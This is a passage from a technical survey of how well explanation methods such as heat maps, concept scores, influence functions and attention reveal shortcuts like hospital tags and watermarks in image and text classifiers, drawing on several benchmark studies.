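Under the cause-for-concern measure, an unknown shortcut is one that is missing from the images the user inspects. But an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags may still have tagged radiographs in the test set and notice that the maps highlight the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the padding around their aeroplane photographs in a similar way. The measure therefore describes the hardest case, in which the user has no example of the shortcut.

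### How far to trust the similarity scores

For heat maps, all these figures are values of structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images one small window at a time. For a window *a* in one image and the matching window *b* in the other, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where *μ* is the mean brightness, *σ²* the variance and *σ_ab* the covariance. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ keep the denominator away from zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They note that unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

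That scale works poorly for heat maps, which can be mostly black. Two black windows match perfectly, so an entirely black map would score above 0.9 against a map that marks only a small tag. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence that a map highlights the tag. Guided Backprop has the highest value in every row of the table, both for the measure where a high value is good and for those where it is bad, as one would expect if its maps contained more black.

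The score also depends on the assumed range of values. With the usual constants, two unrelated noise maps with equal means have a score of about 0.01 if the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that range. If the standard deviation is 0.5% of the range, the score is about 0.95, because *c*₂ then outweighs the variances.

A fairer comparison is between the same method's results on networks that use the tag and networks that do not. For Integrated Gradients on the hand radiographs, similarity to the tag alone was 0.67 when the network used the tag and 0.46 when it did not. For the plain gradient, the values were 0.65 and 0.56. By this comparison, Integrated Gradients was more sensitive than the plain gradient to whether the network relied on the tag, although their detection scores were similar (0.67 and 0.65).

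The cause-for-concern results are even harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the study's own scale, so their maps did change when the network used the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still count this as a failure to detect the shortcut. They may be right, because two normal networks from different training runs could also produce rather different maps. The study lacks a baseline for how similar those maps would be. If their similarity were about 0.37, the methods' scores would give no warning of the shortcut, and if it were 0.8, they would give a strong one.

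Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, measured shortcut detection without SSIM. Their networks diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, and the planted shortcut was either a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or a dark area across the lower part of the image. They kept only images for which adding the shortcut changed the diagnosis. For each image, they calculated what share of the shortcut's pixels were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution, a measure on which an all-black attribution map scores zero.

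Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, so its first place in the earlier study was probably misleading. The best results came from SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions, and from Attri-Net, a network that makes a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the thin vertical lines. Sun and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding shortcuts. But their test covers only images that contain the shortcut, so it does not contradict the finding about unknown shortcuts.

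### Concepts and training images

When Adebayo and colleagues tested for each shortcut specifically, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. To simulate an unknown shortcut, they then tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between normal networks and networks that used a shortcut, so a user who tested only such concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

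An existing extension of the method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of the images tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Influence functions could reveal a known shortcut because they brought up more tagged training images for tagged test images when the network used the tag. But they could also mislead when judged by the common check of whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. Networks that used the shortcut did better on this check because the tag appeared in only one class, so a faulty network could look more trustworthy than a sound one.

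### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned in advance that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

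| Explanation | Uninformed: normal | Uninformed: uses shortcut | Informed: normal | Informed: uses shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed participants with concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. This makes sense because a chart of concept scores labels each concept, so someone who already suspects a tag only has to find its bar. Someone reading a heat map has to work out what a bright patch means.

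None of the uninformed groups clearly rejected the faulty classifier. With SmoothGrad or concept scores, the median rating fell from 4 for the normal classifier to 3 for the faulty one, while with predictions alone it stayed at 4. These two explanations seem to have made people hesitate without persuading them that something was wrong. Influence functions did not have this effect, since the median was 3 for both classifiers.

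A deployment rating also measures only indirectly whether someone noticed the shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have seen the problem and thought it tolerable.

Citations of the study can easily omit the distinction between known and unknown shortcuts. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists the study among the evidence against explanations, as a finding that they "may be unable to detect spurious correlations". This summary omits that the methods could detect visible tags and stripes once someone thought to look for them.

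### The reply: Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first objected to the measures. They built artificial heat maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. The ideal maps marked the stripe if the network used it and the object if the network was normal, while the random maps were pure noise.

The false-alarm similarity was 0.990 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones. The ideal maps for tagged images had almost nothing in common, since one kind marked the stripe and the other the object, yet by SSIM they were nearly identical. Random maps scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut. Black areas and small values could both inflate SSIM.

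Their alternative is to train a second classifier to decide whether an explanation came from a network that uses the shortcut. Its accuracy on explanations from new networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Unlike SSIM, the score has the same scale for heat maps, concepts and training images.

The theory behind the score is that the classifier's lowest possible loss, in bits, equals

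$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{normal}}, P_{\text{shortcut}})$$

where *D*_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce explanations with the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of loss.

For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the remaining 30 of each kind provided the test. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two artificial datasets of simple shapes, and the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The heat maps came from Integrated Gradients. The last column covers heat maps for images that did not contain the shortcut and did not belong to the class in which it was planted. All figures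 are percentages:

| Dataset and shortcut | Heat maps | Training images | Concepts | Heat maps, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 61.0 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 100 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 99.7 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |

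Every score is above 50%. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a faulty network almost perfectly from heat maps of images unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that would let a person do the same.

The results show that explanations of ordinary images can contain traces of an unknown shortcut. Such explanations may still be ineffective for users, and Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often imperceptible to people. They asked how much information an explanation contains, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked whether somebody could use it.

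An engineer would also need to know the shortcut in advance to train the second classifier, because it learned from 70 networks that used the same shortcut it later had to detect. A closer test of detecting unknown shortcuts would train the classifier on networks that use a square and test it on networks that use a stripe.

It is also unclear whether the classifier detected reliance on the shortcut or traces of the training images, because the normal networks had trained on clean images and so differed from the others in both respects. A network trained on images with randomly placed squares could serve as a control, since its training data would contain the shortcut but give it no benefit from using it. If the classifier labelled this network as faulty, it would be detecting traces of the training images rather than reliance.

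### Other tests with people

Other experiments have tested related questions with people, with mixed results. The oldest well-known one, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf, and no husky, appeared on snow. Participants judged the classifier before and after seeing explanations, and the explanations helped them notice that it relied on the snow.

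In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the wolf and husky task with a stricter measure. The task's 242 participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new images without any heat maps. After three rounds, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, and those who had studied SmoothGrad maps predicted 78.0%. People who had seen no maps predicted 62.9%. Those who had studied maps marking whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier, predicted 61.4%, so the benefit did not come from simply paying closer attention.

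Heat maps can therefore help people discover a shortcut, but this task made it easy. The background was visible in every photograph, and the classifier was wrong on half of them, so participants saw many examples from the minority groups. An engineer with a few correctly classified radiographs has much less evidence. The maps did not significantly help participants with a second task, which used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there, which is a problem when both classes look alike in that place.

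The experiment by Sixt and colleagues resembles the informed condition of the 200-person study, because participants received a list of five features and had to say which ones mattered to a model. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal that differed in the position of their legs, and colour and shape were shortcuts. People who saw a plain grid of images, sorted by the model's output, answered correctly 80.8% of the time. Those who saw automatically discovered concepts were right only 32.2% of the time, worse than guessing. Those who saw counterfactuals, which alter an image until the model changes its answer, were right 84.5% of the time, not significantly better than with the grid.

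The poor result for concepts is compatible with the success of concept activation with the dog classifiers, because participants in that study saw scores for concepts that someone had already named. Participants here had to work out from highlighted regions whether a concept stood for colour, shape or legs, which all occupy the same pixels. Counterfactuals made the colour shortcut easier to find, with 82.3% correct answers compared with 59.2% for the grid, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

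In the most realistic test, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from either a standard AI model or a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

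These explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Unlike the engineer with untagged radiographs, the clinicians could see the shortcut and had the medical knowledge to recognise it as irrelevant. Better attribution methods would not have solved this problem, because the clinicians did not act on what the explanations already showed.

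## Watermarked cats and dogs: reliance or visual prominence?

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that heat maps highlight a hospital tag partly because it stands out. The same may be true of the best-known success of heat maps, in which they highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier used to recognise horses. The maps might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

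### The watermark in the horse pictures

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC have a copyright tag, usually in the lower left corner. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on this collection. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 80.5% and 81.6%, so the test scores did not reveal a problem. But layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network and the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier.

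Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by editing the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier classified it as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction or its heat map.

These edits show, independently of any heat map, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Later accounts give the heat maps much of the credit for this finding. Samek and Müller, in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cite the case as an example of explanations helping to detect such classifiers. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) used another kind of heat map on the same horse images and took highlighted watermarks as a sign that its own network had learned them. This inference is valid only if the maps would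 have looked different for a network that did not use the watermark.

### Three training sets

Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested the inference in *Feature salience*, published in February 2026. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made a translucent pale logo with some text, covering 12% of the image. They then prepared three versions of the data:

- **Confounded:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark, so it is a shortcut.
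- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so it does not predict the label.
- **No watermark:** none of the images have it.

They trained 25 small image networks on each version, and the balanced ones serve as control models. The table shows the average AUC for telling dogs from cats:

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
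| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Going from confounded to balanced test data is a group shift, because only the frequency of the watermark within each class changes. The confounded networks' scores fell by 13 points, but the balanced networks' scores did not fall, so the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. They had also learned a good deal about cats and dogs, since a rule that used only the watermark would fall further, from 0.80 on confounded data to 0.50 on balanced data.

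### Four explanations for a highlighted watermark

The researchers made two versions of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heat maps for both. They took the absolute value of each attribution and averaged it over the three colour channels. The relative importance of the watermarked area is then

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

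where *a_i* is the importance of pixel *i*, *W* is the set of *D_w* pixels that the watermark covers, and *D* is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 1 means that these pixels are as important as the average pixel. A value of 2 means that the watermark, with 12% of the pixels, gets 24% of the attribution.

*Feature salience* lists four possible reasons for a high value, each with its own prediction:

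| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the watermark predicts the label | High for confounded networks only. Similar with and without the watermark in the image, since its absence suggests a cat. |
| Suppression: the network uses the watermark to cancel out noise | Higher for balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks, and slightly higher still for confounded ones. |
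| Novelty: the network has never met a watermark | High only for networks trained without watermarks, on images that have one. |
| Salience: the watermark stands out in the image | High whenever the image has a watermark, whatever the training. |

The heat maps came from Integrated Gradients and four other methods. Gradient SHAP is closely related to it and averages gradients between the image and a baseline. Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network. The other two are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation: LRP-ε adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. These are the average values for dogs, with those for cats similar or somewhat higher in most cases:

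| Method | Confounded: with watermark | Confounded: without | Balanced: with watermark | Balanced: without | No watermark in training: with watermark | No watermark in training: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 2.31 | 1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.04 | 2.26 | 1.19 |
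| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 2.87 | 1.15 |

For most methods, the value was around 2 with a watermark and around 1 without one, under all three kinds of training. Across all networks, whether the watermark was present explained 45% to 67% of the variance, depending on the method. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2 or 3%.

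Salience is the only one of the four explanations that predicts high values for all three kinds of network. It doesn't explain why the values were highest for networks trained without watermarks, so novelty probably contributed too. Those values may also be partly faithful, because the same networks did worse on images with watermarks, and worst when most of the watermarks were on dogs. This pattern suggests that the watermark made them more likely to answer "cat".

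### Edges, brightness and the meaning of zero

The study also made "heat maps" without using a network, including one from a Laplace filter, which detects edges. At each pixel, the filter adds up the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so a uniform area gives zero and a sharp edge gives a large number. For dogs, this filter scored 1.58 with the watermark and 1.05 without it, close to the scores for Integrated Gradients on the balanced networks. A score of about 1.6 is therefore no evidence that a network relies on the watermark, because an edge filter gets nearly the same score.

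Edge filters are a useful baseline elsewhere too. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid simple block shapes in noisy images, so they knew which pixels carried information about the label. They tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of model. Popular methods often failed to find the shapes significantly better than an edge filter or random noise.

The watermark adds contrast, which an edge filter responds to, but it also makes the image brighter. To separate these two effects, the 2026 study repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest colour and 0 for the lightest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them performed about as well as before. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present, while Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave it less.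 Integrated Gradients also gave it less, except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) had already shown how the encoding can change a heat map. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, so it adds 1.8 to the output. If its value is lowered by 1, to −0.1, and 2 is added to the network's constant term to compensate, the output stays the same and the gradient is still 2. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value gives 1.8 before the shift and −0.2 after it. In experiments with handwritten digits, shifting every pixel in this way changed the maps from relevance propagation and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. It didn't change the maps from plain gradients, or from Integrated Gradients with the darkest pixel value as the baseline.

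In the inverted images, zero means white, so a pale watermark brings pixels closer to zero. That would explain why three of the methods gave it less importance. "Salience" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because the watermark was just as visible to a person as before. For these methods, a pixel's distance from zero seems to have mattered more than how much the watermark stood out.

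A second experiment in *Feature salience* supports the same conclusion. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness. Although a dark image was as informative as a bright one, four of the five methods gave the lightness values less importance in dark images and more in bright ones, however the network had been trained.

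Deconvolution was the exception. After confounded training, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images than in normal ones, but it showed no noticeable difference after balanced training or training on normal images only. A faithful method should behave this way, although Deconvolution did no better than the other methods on the watermarks.

### Features that help without predicting the label

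Suppression, one of the four explanations, can also mislead someone who is looking for shortcuts. A suppressor variable does not predict the label, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe an example with two features. The label *z* is +1 or −1. The feature *x*₁ is the label plus some noise η, and *x*₂ is the noise alone. If the noise is −2, 0 or 2, there are six cases, which we can take to be equally common:

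| Label *z* | Noise η | *x*₁ = *z* + η | *x*₂ = η | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The values of *x*₂ are the same for both labels, so a model that uses only *x*₂ can do no better than guess. A model that uses only *x*₁ can be right in only four of the six cases, because the values 1 and −1 occur with both labels. A model that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ is always right.

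The gradient of this perfect model is 1 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂, so both features look equally important. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 3 and −2 in the top row of the table. Wilming and colleagues show that SHAP, LIME (which imitates a model with a simpler one near a single input) and several other methods also attribute importance to the suppressor. Its weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

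Whether this is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex affected the prediction might wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

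Crediting *x*₂ is still faithful to the model. If *x*₂ in the top row changes from 2 to 0, the output changes from 1 to 3, so the model does use it. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on a shortcut. A group-shift test would avoid that mistake, because the model is right in every row of the table, and its accuracy would not fall if some rows became more common and others rarer.

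Some methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero by using the data as well as the model. One of them measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. But this method would also give a score of 1 to a third feature equal to *z*, even if the model ignored that feature completely.

The watermark could have been a suppressor for the balanced networks. A network might recover the appearance of a dog's ear under the watermark by comparing the watermarked pixels there with those over plain background. But the watermark received less importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without it, whereas suppression predicts more.

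### How much did training matter?

The figure of 2 or 3% makes the effect of training look smaller than it would be for someone inspecting a watermarked image. Half of the images behind that figure had no watermark, and on those the confounded and balanced networks hardly differed. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked dogs alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 12% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and 21% for LRP-αβ. (Each value is an average over five networks, so single heat maps would vary more.)

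Adding the watermark to a dog also raised the LRP-αβ score more for confounded networks (0.93) than for balanced ones (0.65). The study's title, which says that salience and "not task-informativeness" drives explanations, is therefore too strong for this method. The text itself says that informativeness cannot be completely ruled out as a contributing factor.

Taking absolute values may have hidden another difference between the networks. Suppose four watermark pixels have attributions of +1, +1, +1 and +1 towards "dog" in one network, and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in another. The average absolute value is 1 in both, but the watermark adds 4 to the score for "dog" in the first network and nothing in the second. The watermark should raise the score for "dog" in a confounded network, but there is no reason to expect this in a balanced one. This could have been tested with a measure that kept the signs.

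It is also hard to say how large the difference should have been. The confounded networks relied only partly on the watermark, so even a perfect method might have shown a modest increase. Measuring how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added would give a better idea of how large an increase to expect.

The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and no pretraining, and the watermark was large and bright, so the results might differ for other networks or less obvious shortcuts. All the methods ran with their default settings. The researchers chose this deliberately, because tuning a method to find the right features requires knowing those features in advance, and users normally don't know them.

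The horse pictures gave a different result. The neural network's heat maps did not highlight the tag, although it was equally visible to both classifiers. Those maps came from LRP-αβ, the method that responded most strongly to watermarks in the experiment with cats and dogs, so visual prominence alone does not always cause a watermark to be highlighted. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-ε for much of the Fisher vector calculation, so differences between the two horse classifiers' maps may come partly from the method.

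### Choosing a control model

A cleaner comparison keeps the design and the attribution method the same and changes only what the network has learned. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) did this by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene. They trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When they removed the objects, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7% for the object network and rose from 94.0% to 95.5% for the scene network. A faithful method should therefore give the objects more attribution in the object network than in the scene network, and they scored methods by the size of this difference.

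In a second series, Yang and Kim trained networks to name the scene after pasting a dog into every image of one scene class, then two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the scene when only one class has dogs and is useless when all ten do. The attribution that Grad-CAM and TCAV, the concept method, gave to the dog closely followed how much accuracy the networks lost when the dog was removed. The other methods' attributions changed much less, and Guided Backprop's hardly changed at all.

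The 2026 study did not test Grad-CAM or TCAV, so its conclusion may not apply to them. Achara and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of faces changed as gender became a less useful shortcut. Their method compares each network with a control.

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. With Integrated Gradients, watermarked dog images score 1.80 on average in a confounded network. They score 1.64 in the balanced control, which correctly suggests that the confounded network relies on the watermark more. But they score 2.31 in a network trained without watermarks, which would suggest the opposite. A good control should therefore be trained on data where the watermark appears but does not help predict the label.

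Someone can build such a control only if they already know about the watermark. A heat map can still help them notice it. The quickest way to check whether the model relies on the watermark is then to edit the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

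## Planted shortcuts in bird photographs and in text

In the cats-and-dogs experiment, it was unclear how much attribution the watermark deserved. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by making the rest of the input useless for predicting the label. A network that still predicts the label well must be using the planted feature. The paper applied the same procedure to heat maps, attention weights and select-then-predict models.

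### Why high accuracy proves reliance

The procedure has two steps:

1. **Reassign the labels.** Each example keeps its label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, and the limit is 50%.
2. **Alter the inputs.** The experimenters add a feature, such as a watermark, according to the new label. The network can exceed the limit only by using this feature.

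A network that ignored the watermark could not realistically score well by luck. On 200 test images with random labels, it would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of reaching 60% accuracy and less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95%.

Without the first step, a network might ignore the planted feature because the original ones are enough to classify the images. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 dataset of dogs and birds, which had a different background for each animal. A network trained on it could classify the images well from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which a correct heat map should highlight.

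Networks can also use the absence of a feature. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area that the alteration could affect, in images of both classes.

### Five artefacts and five kinds of heat map

For the image experiment, they collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that a network often confused, such as two kinds of tern. They then trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on one pair, with random labels and one artefact that appeared only in the positive class. The artefact was blur around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark of "IMG" and four digits. About 70% of the networks had more than 95% accuracy, and the main comparison used only these.

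The attribution percentage of a region *F* is like the energy score used on Waterbirds, but it takes absolute values instead of dropping negative ones:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here *s_i* is the score of pixel *i*, and *D* is the number of pixels. As with the energy score, a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers. Because these networks depended on the altered region for their accuracy, Zhou and colleagues expected a score near 100% whatever the region's size.

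None of the five methods (SHAP, gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside.

Results also depended on the artefact. A network must rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises during training, so the artefact should also receive more attribution. This trend was clearest for SHAP on watermarks, and weak or erratic for the other methods and artefacts. SHAP also gave watermarks more attribution when the text was larger, although the networks used small watermarks too. This is a limitation because people most need help finding inconspicuous artefacts.

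In another test, Zhou and colleagues raised *r* from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird became useful again. They used the Shapley value to set a minimum for the artefact's share. This value averages what a feature adds to accuracy on its own and what it adds when the other features are already available. For a perfect network, the artefact alone adds 0.5 to the accuracy of guessing. When the bird is available, the artefact adds at least 1 − *r*. The total to be divided is 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least

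$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.5 + (1 - r)\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

or 70% when *r* is 0.8. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as *r* rose, as one would expect, but it did not do so for the other artefacts. The comparison is loose, because SHAP divides the output for a single image and this minimum concerns accuracy over many images.

The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a similar example, in which every training photograph of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the corner. In marked test images, the gradient map peaked on the marker 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM 100% of the time. In unmarked images, they peaked in the same corner 56% and 92% of the time. A user who looks only at unmarked images could therefore miss the shortcut with a gradient map, though probably not with Grad-CAM.

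A map with a low attribution percentage can still be useful. Suppose the artefact covers 10% of an image and its pixels are five times as bright on the map as those elsewhere. A person would see it at once, but its attribution percentage is only 0.5/1.4, or 36%, because the faint values over the rest of the image add up. The expected score of 100% is also slightly too strict, because high accuracy proves that the artefact decides the label, but the bird could still make the network a little more or less confident.

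### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

In the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, with an attention layer that weights the words before the final prediction. Its accuracy was over 97%, and because the labels were random, it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than random weights would give them. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

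In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while the other half used a randomly chosen article. When the first half was informative, its articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. In one run, the informative articles received almost all the attention, but this did not persist when the researchers retrained the network. When the second half was informative, its articles received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%.

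One likely reason is that the LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer weights them. A high weight on "beer" may therefore bring in information about the article before it.

Select-then-predict models did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, one trained with reinforcement learning and one with a continuous approximation, and set an approximate percentage of words for each to select. They scored the rationales by precision, the share of selected words that are informative, and recall, the share of informative words that are selected. If a 100-word review contains eight informative articles, a ten-word rationale that includes seven of them has 70% precision and 87.5% recall.

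In the simple task, both versions scored close to the best possible at every length, except for the continuous version at the shortest length, which tended to select the first few words of the review. In the harder task, the rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but some came from the uninformative half. The reinforcement-learning version made this mistake more often. A reader would probably conclude that these articles had influenced the prediction, although the second network could ignore them.

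### A protocol in six steps

With random labels, the networks had nothing to learn except the artefact. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that an explanation should reveal.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and set the label to match it. Add these examples to the training data, and make a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
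3. Train one network on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
4. Verify reliance. On the shortcut test set, the first network should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the words of the test examples.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the words of the shortcut.

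The synthetic examples made the datasets 20% larger. Networks trained on the mixed data had at least 99.7% accuracy on the shortcut test sets, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Bastings and colleagues also tried test examples in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, much like those in a minority group, and got very similar results.

They used artificial words that did not occur in the original texts, and combined them into three types of shortcut:

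- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" followed by "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

For the last two types, they also put one of the artificial words into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither word was informative by itself. Natural shortcuts can have the same structure. For example, film-review classifiers sometimes rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little without the other words.

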